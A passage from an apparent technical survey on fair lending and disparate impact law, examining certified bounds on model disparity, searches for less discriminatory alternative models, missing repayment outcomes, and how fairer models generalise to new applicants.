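The solver first drops the requirement that the unknowns be whole numbers, which makes the problem much easier. No real model can have a smaller gap than the smallest one in this easier problem, so that gap is a floor. The solver then splits the problem into cases, for example according to whether a feature gets any points, and computes a floor for each. It can discard any case whose floor is above the smallest gap it has already found, so it doesn't have to try every combination of points. As it works, the overall floor rises and the smallest gap found so far falls. When the two meet, the solver has proved that no model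 in the class has a smaller gap.

Suppose the solver stops early, when the smallest gap it has found is 8 points and the floor is 3. A plaintiff can present the model with the 8-point gap, while a defendant can claim only that 3 points of the disparity were unavoidable. If the floor is −2, the defendant has no proof that any disparity was unavoidable.

The first stage, finding the lowest error, also needs a proof. In the Catalan study, Singh and Castillo gave the solver four hours for each of ten runs, and it never proved that it had found the lowest error. The true lowest error may therefore be smaller than the one they used, which would make their cap on errors too loose and let in extra models. If every model under the loose cap had a disparity, so would every model under the correct cap, and a defendant's claim that the disparity was unavoidable would still hold. A plaintiff's claim might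 fail, because a fairer model found under the loose cap might make too many errors to meet the correct one.

Langlade and colleagues avoided both problems by using samples of only 500 people. They gave each run an hour of computing time. If a run ended without a proof, they restarted it from a solution to a stricter version of the problem, since a model that meets tight caps also meets looser ones. Every run produced a proof within five rounds. Vidal and Ferry report that solvers for such problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware, but larger datasets remain difficult.

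### Counting errors or measuring a smooth loss

The 2021 COMPAS audit calculated loss from scores, while Langlade and colleagues count wrong predictions, and the two approaches can admit different models to the set of equally accurate ones. The logistic loss, a common smooth loss, is $-\ln p$ when the model gave probability $p$ to the outcome that occurred. A model that gave the true outcome a 45 percent chance has a loss of 0.8 for that person, and one that gave it a 5 percent chance has a loss of 3.0. With a 50 percent cut-off, each has made one wrong prediction.

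Smooth losses are popular because they are easier to minimise. But a cap on smooth loss can exclude a model that makes few errors if it makes some of them with great confidence. If the excluded model was the fairest, a study would wrongly report its gap as unattainable. Langlade and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated the Rashomon set for this reason. A cap on smooth loss may also admit a model that is often wrong but seldom confident.

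Marx and colleagues had already used integer programming to count actual errors in linear classifiers, but mainly to find out how many predictions could change. Langlade and colleagues applied exact counting to gaps between groups and added the limit on size.

The error rate suits disputes over yes-or-no decisions, such as loan approvals, but it counts every error equally. A lender usually loses more from a default than from rejecting an applicant who would have repaid. A certified bound based on the error rate therefore doesn't show how far the lender could reduce the disparity at the same profit.

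### What a tolerance of 10 percent means

Langlade and colleagues describe their tolerances as 1, 5, 10 and 20 percent, but these are not percentage points of accuracy. They measure how far the cap lies between the best model's error and the error of a constant classifier that always predicts the more common outcome:

$$L(h) \le (1 - p)\,L(h_0) + p\,L(h_{\mathrm{maj}})$$

Here $h_{\mathrm{maj}}$ is the constant classifier and $p$ is the stated percentage. Suppose the best model is wrong about 16 percent of people and the constant classifier about 22 percent, roughly as in the credit data. A tolerance of 10 percent then caps an acceptable alternative's error rate at 16.6 percent. In a sample of 500 people, the best model makes 80 errors and an acceptable alternative can make up to 83. With a tolerance of 20 percent it can make up to 86, and with a tolerance of 1 percent it can make no more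 than 80.

This tolerance is strict by the field's standards. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) describes a 1 to 3 percent drop in accuracy as typical, which would allow 5 to 15 more errors among 500 people. Mata and colleagues use a tolerance of 10 percentage points. On their data, that is wide enough to include a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same prediction, and it would equal a tolerance of 100 percent on Langlade's scale.

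A strict tolerance makes it easier to show that a disparity is unavoidable, because fewer alternative models count as equally accurate. But a cap of three additional errors may be too strict by the standard of Marx and colleagues, which ties the tolerance to statistical uncertainty. For an error rate of 16 percent in a sample of 500, one standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, or 8 people, so the cap may exclude models that are no worse in practice.

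### The experiments

Langlade and colleagues used three datasets. The Adult Income data cover 32,561 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. The credit data cover 29,986 card clients in Taiwan, and the third dataset is ProPublica's COMPAS file. They drew five random training samples of 500 people from each dataset, computed the ranges on each sample, and reported the averages and standard deviations.

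The second model class is decision diagrams, which are flow charts whose branches can rejoin. At each node, a weighted sum of a person's features determines which branch they follow. A diagram with a single node can do everything a scoring system can, so this class is much more flexible, but it is also much harder to read.

These are the average ranges for the selection-rate gap in the credit data, in percentage points. A negative gap means the model predicts default more often for women.

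| Model class and size cap | 1% tolerance | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring systems, up to 15 coefficients | −16.0 to 5.9 | −18.5 to 7.7 | −21.5 to 12.0 | −23.6 to 13.7 |
| Scoring systems, up to 9 coefficients | no model | −9.8 to −1.7 | −12.4 to −0.9 | −17.6 to 5.3 |
| Decision diagrams, up to 7 nodes | −27.9 to 19.3 | −28.0 to 20.0 | −31.0 to 22.9 | −33.0 to 24.4 |
| Decision diagrams, up to 4 nodes | −27.2 to 18.1 | −27.3 to 19.7 | −29.2 to 20.2 | −31.2 to 21.5 |

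The claim about inevitable discrimination rests on the scoring systems with up to 9 coefficients at a tolerance of 10 percent. Their average maximum is −0.9 points, so even the models most favourable to women seem to predict default slightly more often for women than for men. On the same samples, every range for decision diagrams includes zero. Langlade and colleagues infer that a lender free to use decision diagrams could hardly plead business necessity.

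In the income data, a positive gap means the model predicts a high salary more often for men. At a tolerance of 20 percent, the smallest average gap was above zero for every scoring system with fewer than 20 coefficients, so women were always at a disadvantage. The smallest equal opportunity gap, which compares only people who really earned more than $50,000, was below zero at every size, so some of the same small models predicted a high salary more often for women in that group. An employer could therefore truthfully call the disparity in overall predictions unavoidable, while a plaintiff could show that the equal opportunity disparity was avoidable.

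### Was the disparity against women inevitable?

The five maxima average −0.9 points with a standard deviation of 10.8 points, which is incompatible with the claim. If five numbers are all zero or below and average −0.9, their standard deviation can be at most 2.0, which happens when four are zero and the fifth is −4.5. At least one of the maxima must therefore have been positive.

The same average and spread also set a minimum for the highest of the five values. The highest value is as low as possible when four values are equal and the fifth is far below them, which puts the four about 4 points above zero. So in at least one sample, some scoring system met both caps and predicted default for men more often than for women, by at least about 4 points.

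The solver correctly certified the maximum for each sample, but it is a mistake to treat the average of the five maxima as a limit that holds for every sample. The result at a tolerance of 5 percent has the same problem, with an average of −1.7 and a standard deviation of 11.0. A study that claims a disparity is unavoidable should report the most favourable result from any sample, since one exception refutes the claim.

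Each proof also covers only the 500 people in its sample, less than 2 percent of the credit records. The bounds vary widely because they depend on which 500 people the researchers drew. A certificate for the training sample also cannot show whether a model will have the same gap among new applicants.

A larger sample can strengthen or weaken the claim that a disparity is unavoidable. In the COMPAS samples of 500, every scoring system within the 20 percent tolerance had an equal opportunity gap that disadvantaged Black defendants only if the size cap was 6 coefficients or fewer. When Langlade and colleagues increased the sample to 4,000, this was true at every size cap. Flexible models can reach extreme gaps by fitting chance patterns in a small sample, and a larger sample has fewer such patterns.

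### How much depends on the size limit

With 15 coefficients instead of 9, the average range in the credit data includes zero even at the strictest tolerance. The disparity therefore appears unavoidable only because of the size limit, and Langlade and colleagues themselves call 9 an arbitrary value. The limit also reduces accuracy, because no scoring system that small comes within 1 percent of the best.

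A lender that relied on this result would have to explain why it needed such a small model. It couldn't appeal to accuracy, since larger scoring systems are more accurate and some of them don't disadvantage women. It could argue that staff must be able to work out a score by hand or explain it to a rejected customer. That may be a legitimate need, but the lender would then have to prove that it needs 9 coefficients as well as accurate predictions. The argument fails if the lender uses a larger model.

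Langlade and colleagues suggest that business necessity might justify the gap in the income data if the law required very small models. They cite Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent. But Article 13 doesn't limit the number of coefficients, and many people could follow a points table with 20 entries.

The tolerance matters just as much. Even with 9 coefficients, raising it from 10 to 20 percent makes the average range include zero. At the illustrative error rates above, that increase permits 6 additional errors among 500 people instead of 3, and 6 is still near the low end of what researchers usually allow.

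The choice of features also affects the range. The example model gives women two points for being female, which a court might not accept. Removing sex as an input leaves fewer models to choose from, so at the same cap on errors the range can only stay the same or shrink. A proof that every model disadvantages women would still hold. The finding that some decision diagrams avoid this disadvantage might not, because some of the diagrams that favour women may do so by using sex directly.

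The diagrams are also very flexible. With seven nodes and 21 features, a diagram for the credit data has 154 adjustable weights and only has to fit 500 people, so some of the extreme gaps may depend on quirks of the sample. A plaintiff would have to produce a particular diagram and show that it works, rather than rely on the width of the range.

A bound that allows every possible pattern of predictions, as in the example of the 100 applicants, does not depend on a model class. But Langlade and colleagues point out that such bounds can be very loose, and few real models are accurate enough for the bounds to help a defendant. So in practice, a study can usually call a disparity unavoidable only within a class of models that somebody has chosen.

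### Different bounds for the same defendants

For COMPAS, Langlade and colleagues report that scoring systems with 5 coefficients have an average minimum gap of 18.7 points at a tolerance of 20 percent. Every such model appears to predict reoffending much more often for Black defendants than for others. This average is much further from zero than the one for credit, so it is more plausible here that the disparity is unavoidable. However, a comparison with other model classes shows that this claim holds only for very small scoring systems. In this table, a positive gap means more predictions of reoffending for Black defendants, except in the study of rule lists, which reports a gap by race without specifying the groups.

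| Models fitted to the COMPAS data | Tolerance | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring systems, up to 5 coefficients | 20% of the way to the constant classifier | 18.7 points |
| Rule lists, up to 3 rules | 1 percentage point | 10 points |
| Rule lists, up to 3 rules | 7 percentage points | 2 points |
| Logistic models in the 2021 audit | 1% of COMPAS's loss | −6 points |
| Decision diagrams, up to 4 nodes | 1% of the way to the constant classifier | −10 points |
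| Decision diagrams, up to 4 nodes | 20% of the way to the constant classifier | −34 points |

The 2021 audit and the study of scoring systems measured different things, so their results may not conflict even though they seem to. The audit compared Black with white defendants, while Langlade and colleagues compared Black defendants with everyone else. The audit measured the gap in average scores, which is often smaller than the gap in yes-or-no predictions. The audit also allowed random mixtures of models and reported results for people outside the training data.

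The study that found an unavoidable gap used scoring systems that had to combine yes-or-no features with whole-number points, while the audit, which found no such gap, could use exact ages and fractional weights. Simplicity alone doesn't explain the different results, because the audit's formula, based on age and prior offences, has six coefficients, only one more than the scoring systems had. A county that relied on the 18.7-point figure to call its disparity unavoidable would have to explain why it couldn't use a formula with two inputs.

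### From an unavoidable gap to an unavoidable violation

Even if the whole range lies on one side of zero, disparate impact law requires more than a nonzero gap. Suppose a lender's model predicts default for 10 percent of men and 10.9 percent of women, a gap of −0.9 points. Approving everyone else means approving 90 percent of men and 89.1 percent of women. The ratio of these rates is 0.99, far above four fifths, and in a sample of 500 the difference could easily be due to chance. The lender wouldn't need a business necessity defence for such a gap.

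The bound also would not help a lender with a larger disparity. If its deployed model has a gap of −12 points and the certified maximum is −0.9, the proof establishes only that 0.9 points are unavoidable, which is less than a tenth of the disparity. The lender would still have to justify the other 11.1 points.

A solver could test a legal threshold directly. Cen and colleagues expect courts to look at selection rates, which appear both in the four-fifths rule and in New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rates at which two groups receive the favourable outcome, the four-fifths rule requires

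$$r_2 \ge 0.8\,r_1 \quad \text{and} \quad r_1 \ge 0.8\,r_2$$

Both conditions are linear in the predictions, so a researcher can add them to the program alongside the caps on errors and size. The solver then either finds a model that passes the screen or proves that no model in the class does. Such a proof would help a defendant much more than a bound slightly above zero.

Even this would apply only to models, and an organisation may have choices that no model represents. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers cases where there are more qualified candidates than places. Many different selections are then equally useful, and the Rashomon set may not reflect them. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, 30 of the 50 people in one group are qualified, and 20 of the 50 in the other. A perfect model marks all the qualified applicants as suitable and has a gap of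 20 points. But if the employer has only 20 jobs, it can hire 10 qualified people from each group, which leaves no gap and no unqualified hires. A certified bound on the model's gap would be correct, but the disparity in hiring would still be avoidable.

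## Credit scoring: exact search for alternatives and missing repayment outcomes

Lenders already run searches like the ones a disparate impact case would depend on. In the interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), many participants said that when a model fails their firm's disparity test, the firm looks for one with similar performance and a smaller disparity. They also said that regulators have never prescribed a method. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), lenders often accept an alternative that performs within one or two percentage points of the current model, or within its confidence interval. Some accept a less accurate alternative if it still beats an earlier version of their own system.

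*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) proposes an exact search instead. The search compares a lender's current model with every linear model and is meant either to find a fairer one that serves the lender equally well or to prove that none exists. Either result could matter in claims under the Fair Housing Act and, subject to a 2026 federal credit rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and the missing data weakens both results.

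### Why a lender needs two caps

Because a default usually costs a lender more than a rejected good customer, a cap on the overall error rate doesn't protect its profit. Suppose a repaid loan earns interest $R$ and a default loses the amount lent, $L$. Approving an applicant who will repay with probability $p$ brings in $pR - (1-p)L$ on average, so the lender profits if

$$p > \frac{L}{L+R}$$

If it takes three good loans to cover one default, this threshold is 75 percent. Two models that each make 20 errors can then differ greatly in profit. One might reject 20 people who would have repaid and lose $20R$ in interest, while the other approves 20 people who default and loses $60R$.

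Gillis and colleagues therefore cap the two kinds of error separately. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who would repay whom the model rejects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who would default whom it approves. If $h_{\mathrm{dep}}$ is the deployed model, the search is

$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \Delta(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{FNR}(h) \le \mathrm{FNR}(h_{\mathrm{dep}}) + \varepsilon_1, \quad \mathrm{FPR}(h) \le \mathrm{FPR}(h_{\mathrm{dep}}) + \varepsilon_2$$

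The tolerances $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are normally zero. In the experiments, $\Delta$ is the difference between two groups' false negative rates, which is the size of the equal opportunity gap.

In this simple setting, a model that meets both caps cannot reduce the profit. But the caps also exclude some models that would earn more. For example, they exclude a model that approves one more defaulter and 25 more good customers, although a lender with these costs would prefer it.

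### An alternative or a proof

The search is a mixed-integer program like the one Langlade and colleagues used, so the solver returns the best model found and a lower bound on the gap. If no linear model meets both caps, the solver returns "no solution", which Gillis and colleagues call a refutation. This cannot happen if the deployed model is linear, because it meets its own caps. The lender would then need a lower bound close enough to the current gap to show that any improvement would be negligible.

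The program as printed includes only the first of the two conditions that Langlade and colleagues use to link a model's weights to its error markers, so the reported gap may be smaller than the real one. A refutation would still hold, because omitting a condition can lower the minimum gap but not raise it. A plaintiff who presents an alternative model should recalculate the gap from that model's actual predictions.

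The alternative is a single fixed model, whereas FaiRS produces random mixtures. Gillis and colleagues consider a fixed model essential in lending, because under a random mixture a rejected applicant could get a loan by applying again.

### Eighteen audits

Gillis and colleagues tried the search on three datasets: 10,459 credit records from the scoring company FICO, 1,000 German credit records and the US census data on income. They compared men with women in the German and census data, and people with thin credit files with those with full ones in the FICO data. Lenders use file thickness as a proxy in internal audits, although it is not a protected trait.

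For each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, as the deployed models. They audited both under three conditions: normal lending, tighter lending standards, and a market with 10 percent fewer people who repay. That makes 18 audits, with an hour of computing time for each. These are four of the results, in percent, with the deployed model's figure first:

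| Data, deployed model and condition | Gap | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, logistic regression, normal | 13.9 → 3.3 | 52.3 → 50.9 | 9.6 → 8.6 |
| FICO, logistic regression, fewer repay | 13.9 → 9.5 | 52.3 → 50.6 | 9.6 → 7.2 |
| German, random forest, normal | 10.1 → 0.0 | 17.7 → 0.0 | 47.5 → 49.2 |
| Income, logistic regression, normal | 0.9 → 0.0 | 84.0 → 81.8 | 1.2 → 1.1 |

In every audit, the search found a model with a smaller gap, though sometimes only with a small tolerance. In the first FICO audit, it cut the gap by more than three quarters and reduced both kinds of error. The solver ran out of time in that audit, so a smaller gap may be possible.

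The solver certified its answer as optimal in 14 of the 18 audits, and the alternative's gap was 0.0 percent in 14 audits as well. A gap cannot be smaller than zero, so an answer with no gap would be easy to certify as optimal. If these are the same 14 audits, the solver never proved that a deployed model's disparity had to remain above some positive level.

Gillis and colleagues report only one case in which no suitable linear alternative exists, the random forest on the German data when no tolerance is allowed. The percentages in the table correspond to 59 people who defaulted and 141 who repaid. The random forest approves 28 of the people who defaulted and rejects 25 of those who repaid. The linear alternative approves 29 and rejects none, so it exceeds the strict cap on approved defaulters by one. The reported result looks doubtful, because a slightly higher cut-off on the same linear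 model would probably exclude one defaulter before it excluded more than 25 people who repaid, and the model would then meet both caps.

The comparison also favours the alternatives, because Gillis and colleagues trained the deployed models on 60 percent of each dataset but fitted the alternatives directly to the 20 percent used for the audit. With 56 features and only 200 people in the German audit, a linear model can fit many of them by chance. On the remaining 20 percent, which neither model had seen, the alternative still had the smaller gap in 15 of 18 cases, but it met both strict caps in only two, both on the income data. In the first FICO audit, the alternative's gap on these new people was 2.3 percent, compared with 10.2 percent for the deployed model, but both its error rates were about a percentage point higher. It therefore fails the strict definition, though the difference is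 within the margin of one or two points that many lenders use in practice.

### Repayment is known only for funded loans

A lender can calculate the selection-rate gap for all its applicants because this requires only their features and the model. The other quantities in this search, including the false negative rate, the false positive rate and the equal opportunity gap, also depend on who would repay, and the lender doesn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The COMPAS audit had the same selective labels problem.

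More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem of missing outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example in which outcomes are known for a quarter of a population, and half of these are positive. One model always predicts a positive outcome and another always predicts a negative one, so each is wrong on half the known cases. If all the hidden outcomes are negative, the first model is wrong for 87.5 percent of the population and the second for 12.5 percent. If they are all positive, these figures are reversed. The records are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them would not show which model is more accurate.

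Lenders often have no repayment outcomes for whole categories of applicants. Mansouri examined 2012 data from the online lender LendingClub, in which 53,367 of 390,644 applications led to loans. Another 180,903 applications had credit scores below 660, a range in which the company made no loans.

### Two hundred loan applicants

Missing repayment outcomes can invalidate an apparent proof, as a small example shows. A lender has 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups, and knows whether each applicant has a good credit score and a steady record of paying rent.

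| Record | Group 1 | Group 2 | Funded | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good score and steady rent | 40 | 40 | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Good score only | 30 | 10 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Steady rent only | 20 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Neither | 10 | 30 | 0 | unknown | unknown |

The lender's model approves everyone with a good score, which is 70 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second. Suppose the model class has three other rules: approve on steady rent, require both, or accept either. Tested on the funded loans, the four rules perform as follows:

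| Rule | Repayers rejected | Defaulters approved | Selection-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good score (deployed) | 8 | 12 | 20 points |
| Steady rent | 32 | 6 | 0 points |
| Both | 40 | 4 | 0 points |
| Either | 0 | 14 | 20 points |

An alternative may reject at most 8 people who repay and approve at most 12 who default. Only the deployed rule meets both caps, so the lender seems to have proved that the 20-point gap is unavoidable within this class.

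The rent rule fails mainly because the lender made so few loans to people with steady rent alone. There are 40 of them, as many as have a good score alone, but the lender knows the outcome for only 10. Let $r$ be the number of the other 30 who would have repaid. The deployed rule then rejects $8 + r$ people who would repay, and the rent rule still rejects 32. The deployed rule approves 12 defaulters, and the rent rule approves $6 + (30 - r)$. The rent rule meets both caps if

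$$32 \le 8 + r \quad \text{and} \quad 36 - r \le 12$$

Both conditions reduce to $r \ge 24$. (All four rules reject the people with neither, so their outcomes cannot affect the comparison.)

The lender could have closed the gap without more errors of either kind if at least 24 of the 30 would have repaid, but not if fewer would have. Of the 10 people the lender funded, 8 repaid, and the same 80 percent rate would give exactly 24 of the 30. Ten loans are far too few to distinguish 80 percent from 70 or 90, so it is unclear whether the gap was avoidable.

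### The Commonwealth Bank experiment

The usual remedy is to estimate the missing outcomes from the known ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, the 2021 paper with the COMPAS audit, tests this on 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia from people with no earlier relationship with the bank. The bank approved 44.9 percent of the applications on terms that the applicants accepted, and only about 67 of these funded loans (2.0 percent) defaulted within five months.

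Coston and colleagues compared applicants from socioeconomically disadvantaged regions with everyone else. People from those regions made 21.7 percent of the applications but received 19.7 percent of the loans.

Their remedy is imputation by extrapolation. The analyst fits a model of default to the funded applicants, then uses the model's predicted default probability for each unfunded applicant as that applicant's outcome. Someone with a predicted risk of 30 percent counts as three tenths of a default. In a second version, predicted probabilities also replace the funded applicants' known outcomes, which smooths out chance variation.

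Extrapolation depends on two conditions. Among applicants with the same recorded features, those who got loans must be as likely to default as those who did not. Every kind of applicant must also have some chance of funding, because otherwise there are no repayment outcomes to extrapolate from. LendingClub applicants with scores below 660 had no such chance, so they fail the second condition.

Nobody knows whether the unfunded applicants would have defaulted, so Coston and colleagues made the experiment semi-synthetic. They used a larger sample of the bank's applications to train one random forest to predict funding and another to predict default. They drew an artificial funding decision and outcome for each of the 7,414 applications from these forests. They trained their models using only the outcomes of artificially funded loans, and tested them on both funded and unfunded applicants.

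Models that used extrapolation ranked applicants by risk better than those trained on funded loans alone. Combined with FaiRS, extrapolation also reduced the disparity between regions with little loss of performance. When Coston and colleagues tested the same models on funded applicants only, every model's disparity looked smaller than it was among all applicants. Models trained only on funded loans also looked more accurate than they were. A lender that audits its model on its own borrowers may therefore understate its disparity.

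The experiment shows that extrapolation can work when its conditions hold, but not that they hold at a real bank. Coston and colleagues generated both the funding decisions and the defaults from recorded features alone, so the first condition is guaranteed to hold in their data. Because defaults were scarce, they also trained the default forest on samples with far fewer repaid loans. Defaults are therefore probably much more common in the artificial data than at the bank, and the disparities at the bank may differ in size.

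The first condition may well fail for real applicants. Some turn down an offer because a competitor has made a better one, and the lender has no record of this. In the example of the 200 applicants, the 10 people with steady rent who took loans may be those whom other lenders had refused. Their repayment rate would then be too low an estimate for the other 30. If a loan officer had instead picked the 10 most promising, the estimate would be too high.

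Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, replace the first condition with a range. They used 372,346 applications to the same bank, which funded about a third of them. They assumed that unfunded applicants default at least as often as comparable funded ones, but at most $\Gamma$ times as often. At $\Gamma = 1$, which is ordinary extrapolation, the squared error of a credit score they built was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the rest. As $\Gamma$ rises, each figure becomes an interval, and the two intervals first overlap at $\Gamma = 1.69$.

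Someone who doubts the disparity must therefore argue that unfunded applicants might default at least 1.69 times as often as funded applicants with the same record. The choice of measure still matters, because the two income groups barely differed, even at $\Gamma = 1$, on a standard measure of how well the score ranks applicants by risk.

### The frontier with missing outcomes

Rambachan and colleagues bound the performance of one given score. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether any better model exists. They describe each model by its error rate for each of two groups and the size of the gap between those rates. One model dominates another if it is no worse on any of these three measures and better on at least one. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the combinations of the three measures that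 no model dominates. If the deployed model is on the frontier, it does not have a less discriminatory alternative in their sense.

Their model class contains every possible rule based on the recorded features, linear or not, so a result doesn't depend on a choice such as Langlade and colleagues' limit of nine coefficients. Liu and colleagues' definition of an alternative is stricter than Gillis and colleagues' in one respect, because it requires the alternative to maintain accuracy in each group. Suppose that in both groups, 80 percent of the applicants with only a good score or only steady rent would repay. The rent rule then makes as many errors as the deployed rule overall, but 6 more in the first group and 6 fewer in the second. It would therefore count as an alternative under Gillis and colleagues' definition but not under Liu and colleagues'.

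Liu and colleagues' strongest result holds however the lender chose whom to fund. It applies to yes-or-no outcomes, with accuracy measured by the error rate and fairness by the selection-rate gap. The gap is known for all applicants, so only the error rates are uncertain. They show that the worst case for an alternative model is that the deployed model is right about every applicant whose outcome is hidden. Of these applicants, all those it would approve would have repaid, and all those it would reject would have defaulted. An alternative that makes fewer errors than the deployed model in this case will also make fewer whatever the hidden outcomes are.

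Suppose the deployed model would reject 100 applicants with identical records, but the lender funded 60 of them anyway and 55 repaid. Approving all 100 would be wrong for at most 45 people, the 5 who didn't repay and the 40 who weren't funded, while rejecting them all would be wrong for at least 55. Approval is therefore more accurate whatever the 40 would have done. If the lender had funded only 45 and all had repaid, the other 55 might all have defaulted, so approval would not be guaranteed to be more accurate. Reversing a decision is guaranteed to improve accuracy only if more than half of all applicants with the same record received loans and then behaved contrary to the model's prediction.

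Write $e_g(h; \lambda)$ for model $h$'s error rate in group $g$ if the missing outcomes follow pattern $\lambda$. The largest improvement that a challenger can guarantee to both groups is

$$J^* = \max_{|d_{SP}(h)| \,\le\, |d_{SP}(h_{\mathrm{dep}})|} \;\; \min_{\lambda,\, g} \;\big[\, e_g(h_{\mathrm{dep}}; \lambda) - e_g(h; \lambda) \,\big]$$

If $J^*$ is above zero, a single alternative lowers both groups' error rates by at least $J^*$ under every admissible pattern, without widening the gap. If $J^*$ is zero, the deployed model is on the frontier under at least one pattern. This shows only that the data don't rule out the lender's defence, because an alternative may still exist under other patterns.

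A challenger will often find it hard to reach a positive $J^*$. The Commonwealth Bank funded fewer than half of its applicants, so only kinds of applicant funded at well above the average rate could contribute. The theorem also requires both known repayments and known defaults for practically every combination of features. A lender that always follows its model has no outcomes for the people the model rejects, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

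Even a positive $J^*$ guarantees only an improvement in accuracy, not a smaller disparity. The challenger could still reduce the disparity by mixing in a small share of a rule that treats everyone alike, such as rejecting all applicants, while keeping errors below the current level. If $J^*$ is small, the guaranteed reduction would also be small.

With stronger assumptions, Liu and colleagues can estimate the frontier itself. Much like Coston and colleagues, they assume that selection depends only on recorded features and that every kind of applicant has some chance of funding. Each funded applicant can then represent similar applicants who did not get loans. If the lender funds a quarter of the applicants with a certain record, each funded one counts four times.

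They use this to construct a statistical test of the hypothesis that no alternative exists. If the test rejects the hypothesis at the 5 percent level, a challenger has evidence of an alternative. In large samples, the test wrongly rejects at most about 5 percent of the time when no alternative exists. If the test doesn't reject, the lender still hasn't shown that no alternative exists, because the sample may be too small to detect one. A rejection may also reflect better accuracy for one group with no change in the gap, so the challenger should report the size of any reduction in the gap separately.

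The assumption fails if loan officers rely on "soft information" that predicts repayment but is missing from the records, such as impressions from an interview. The paper by Liu and colleagues is a preliminary draft from October 2026 and has no results on lending data yet. The statistical test for the version without assumptions is still in progress.

### What a lender and a challenger can claim

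A lender with a completed refutation can claim that no model in the stated class meets both caps on its funded loans. To extend the claim to all applicants, it has to say how much the unfunded applicants could differ from the funded ones before the proof fails. In the 200-applicant example, the lender could fairly say that if fewer than 80 percent of the unfunded applicants with steady rent would have repaid, the gap is unavoidable within its four rules. It would then need evidence about that repayment rate, and its 10 funded loans provide very little.

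A challenger can claim that an alternative exists if a specific model meets the caps on the funded loans and still meets them across the plausible range of missing outcomes. The claim is strongest if the model meets the caps under every possible pattern of those outcomes. Otherwise, the challenger should state the repayment rate at which the model begins to qualify. This is the same 80 percent rate that the lender has to dispute.

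Either side could look for more information about the people without loans, such as defaults on other credit products, which Rambachan and colleagues mention as a substitute for the missing outcomes. It also helps to choose carefully whose outcomes to look for. Mansouri ranks cases with unknown outcomes by how much each could change the estimate of a model's largest losses, relative to the cost of finding the outcome. In experiments on loans whose repayment he had deliberately hidden, recovering about 16 percent of the outcomes in this order removed a median of 61 percent of the uncertainty, compared with 16 percent when cases were chosen at random. Of the 200 applicants, 70 have unknown outcomes, but the only ones that could change the result are those of the 30 applicants with steady rent alone.

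## Whether a fairer alternative found on old data holds for new applicants

An alternative model can look better on the records used to build it than on new people, even when the lender knows every outcome. This happened with most of the alternatives in Gillis and colleagues' credit audits. A court comparing two models has to use records of past applicants to judge how the models will treat future applicants.

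### What the firm knew and what a court can learn later

A firm builds its model from a dataset that it hopes resembles its future applicants. After deployment, the firm learns who applied and whom the model selected, and a plaintiff may obtain these records in litigation. Laufer and colleagues point out that the new records are enough to compare selection-rate gaps but not accuracy, because outcomes can take years to appear and are often missing for rejected applicants.

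An obvious compromise is to measure accuracy on the old data and the gap on the new data. Laufer and colleagues show that this test is far too easy to pass. Their Proposition 1 states that if no two applicants are identical, some rule has perfect accuracy on one dataset and zero disparity on another. One such rule is

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \text{ matches an old applicant whose outcome was negative} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

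No two applicants have identical features, so the rule can identify each person by their features. It rejects exactly those old applicants who had negative outcomes, so it makes no mistakes on the old data. No new applicant matches an old one, so the rule selects all the new applicants. Both groups then have a selection rate of 100 percent, and the gap between them is zero.

No employer could use this rule, but a court can't solve the problem by banning rules that memorise people. A nearest-neighbour model, a standard method that gives each person the outcome of the most similar person on record, also makes no mistakes on its own training data. A large enough neural network can do the same. Laufer and colleagues conclude that no clear line separates their absurd rule from ordinary machine learning, so measured performance alone is not enough to define a less discriminatory alternative.

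### Projected performance and reasonableness

Developers normally guard against memorisation by testing a model on held-out data. Laufer and colleagues argue that a court has no such data, because a plaintiff may have used all the available records to find the alternative. They therefore propose counting a model as a less discriminatory alternative if one can reasonably project that it will be at least as accurate as the firm's model and have a significantly smaller selection-rate gap.

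Whether it is reasonable to expect a fairer model's advantage on old data to hold for new applicants depends partly on how complex the two models are. If both are decision trees of the same depth, the one that does better on representative data will probably do better on new applicants. But if the firm uses a logistic regression because it has little data, and the plaintiff offers a large neural network, better results on the same records are much weaker evidence. Laufer and colleagues give no formula for such cases and expect courts to decide them individually.

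Courts may have other ways to test the fairer model. A neutral expert could set aside some records for testing before either side sees them, or run both models on the next few months of applicants. The second approach would quickly show the gap between groups, but accuracy would take longer to measure.

A court also has to decide which data a projection may use. Suppose a firm tests two models before launch, finds a gap of 10 points for each, and picks one arbitrarily. Among the first year's applicants, the chosen model has a gap of 14 points, and the other would have had a gap of 7. A plaintiff can now present the other model as an alternative, although the firm had no way of knowing before launch that its gap would be smaller. Laufer and colleagues think that data from before deployment are the better basis for judging whether the firm did something wrong. The best projection for preventing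 future discrimination uses everything known by the time of the dispute. They leave the conflict between these aims to the courts.

### Which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible

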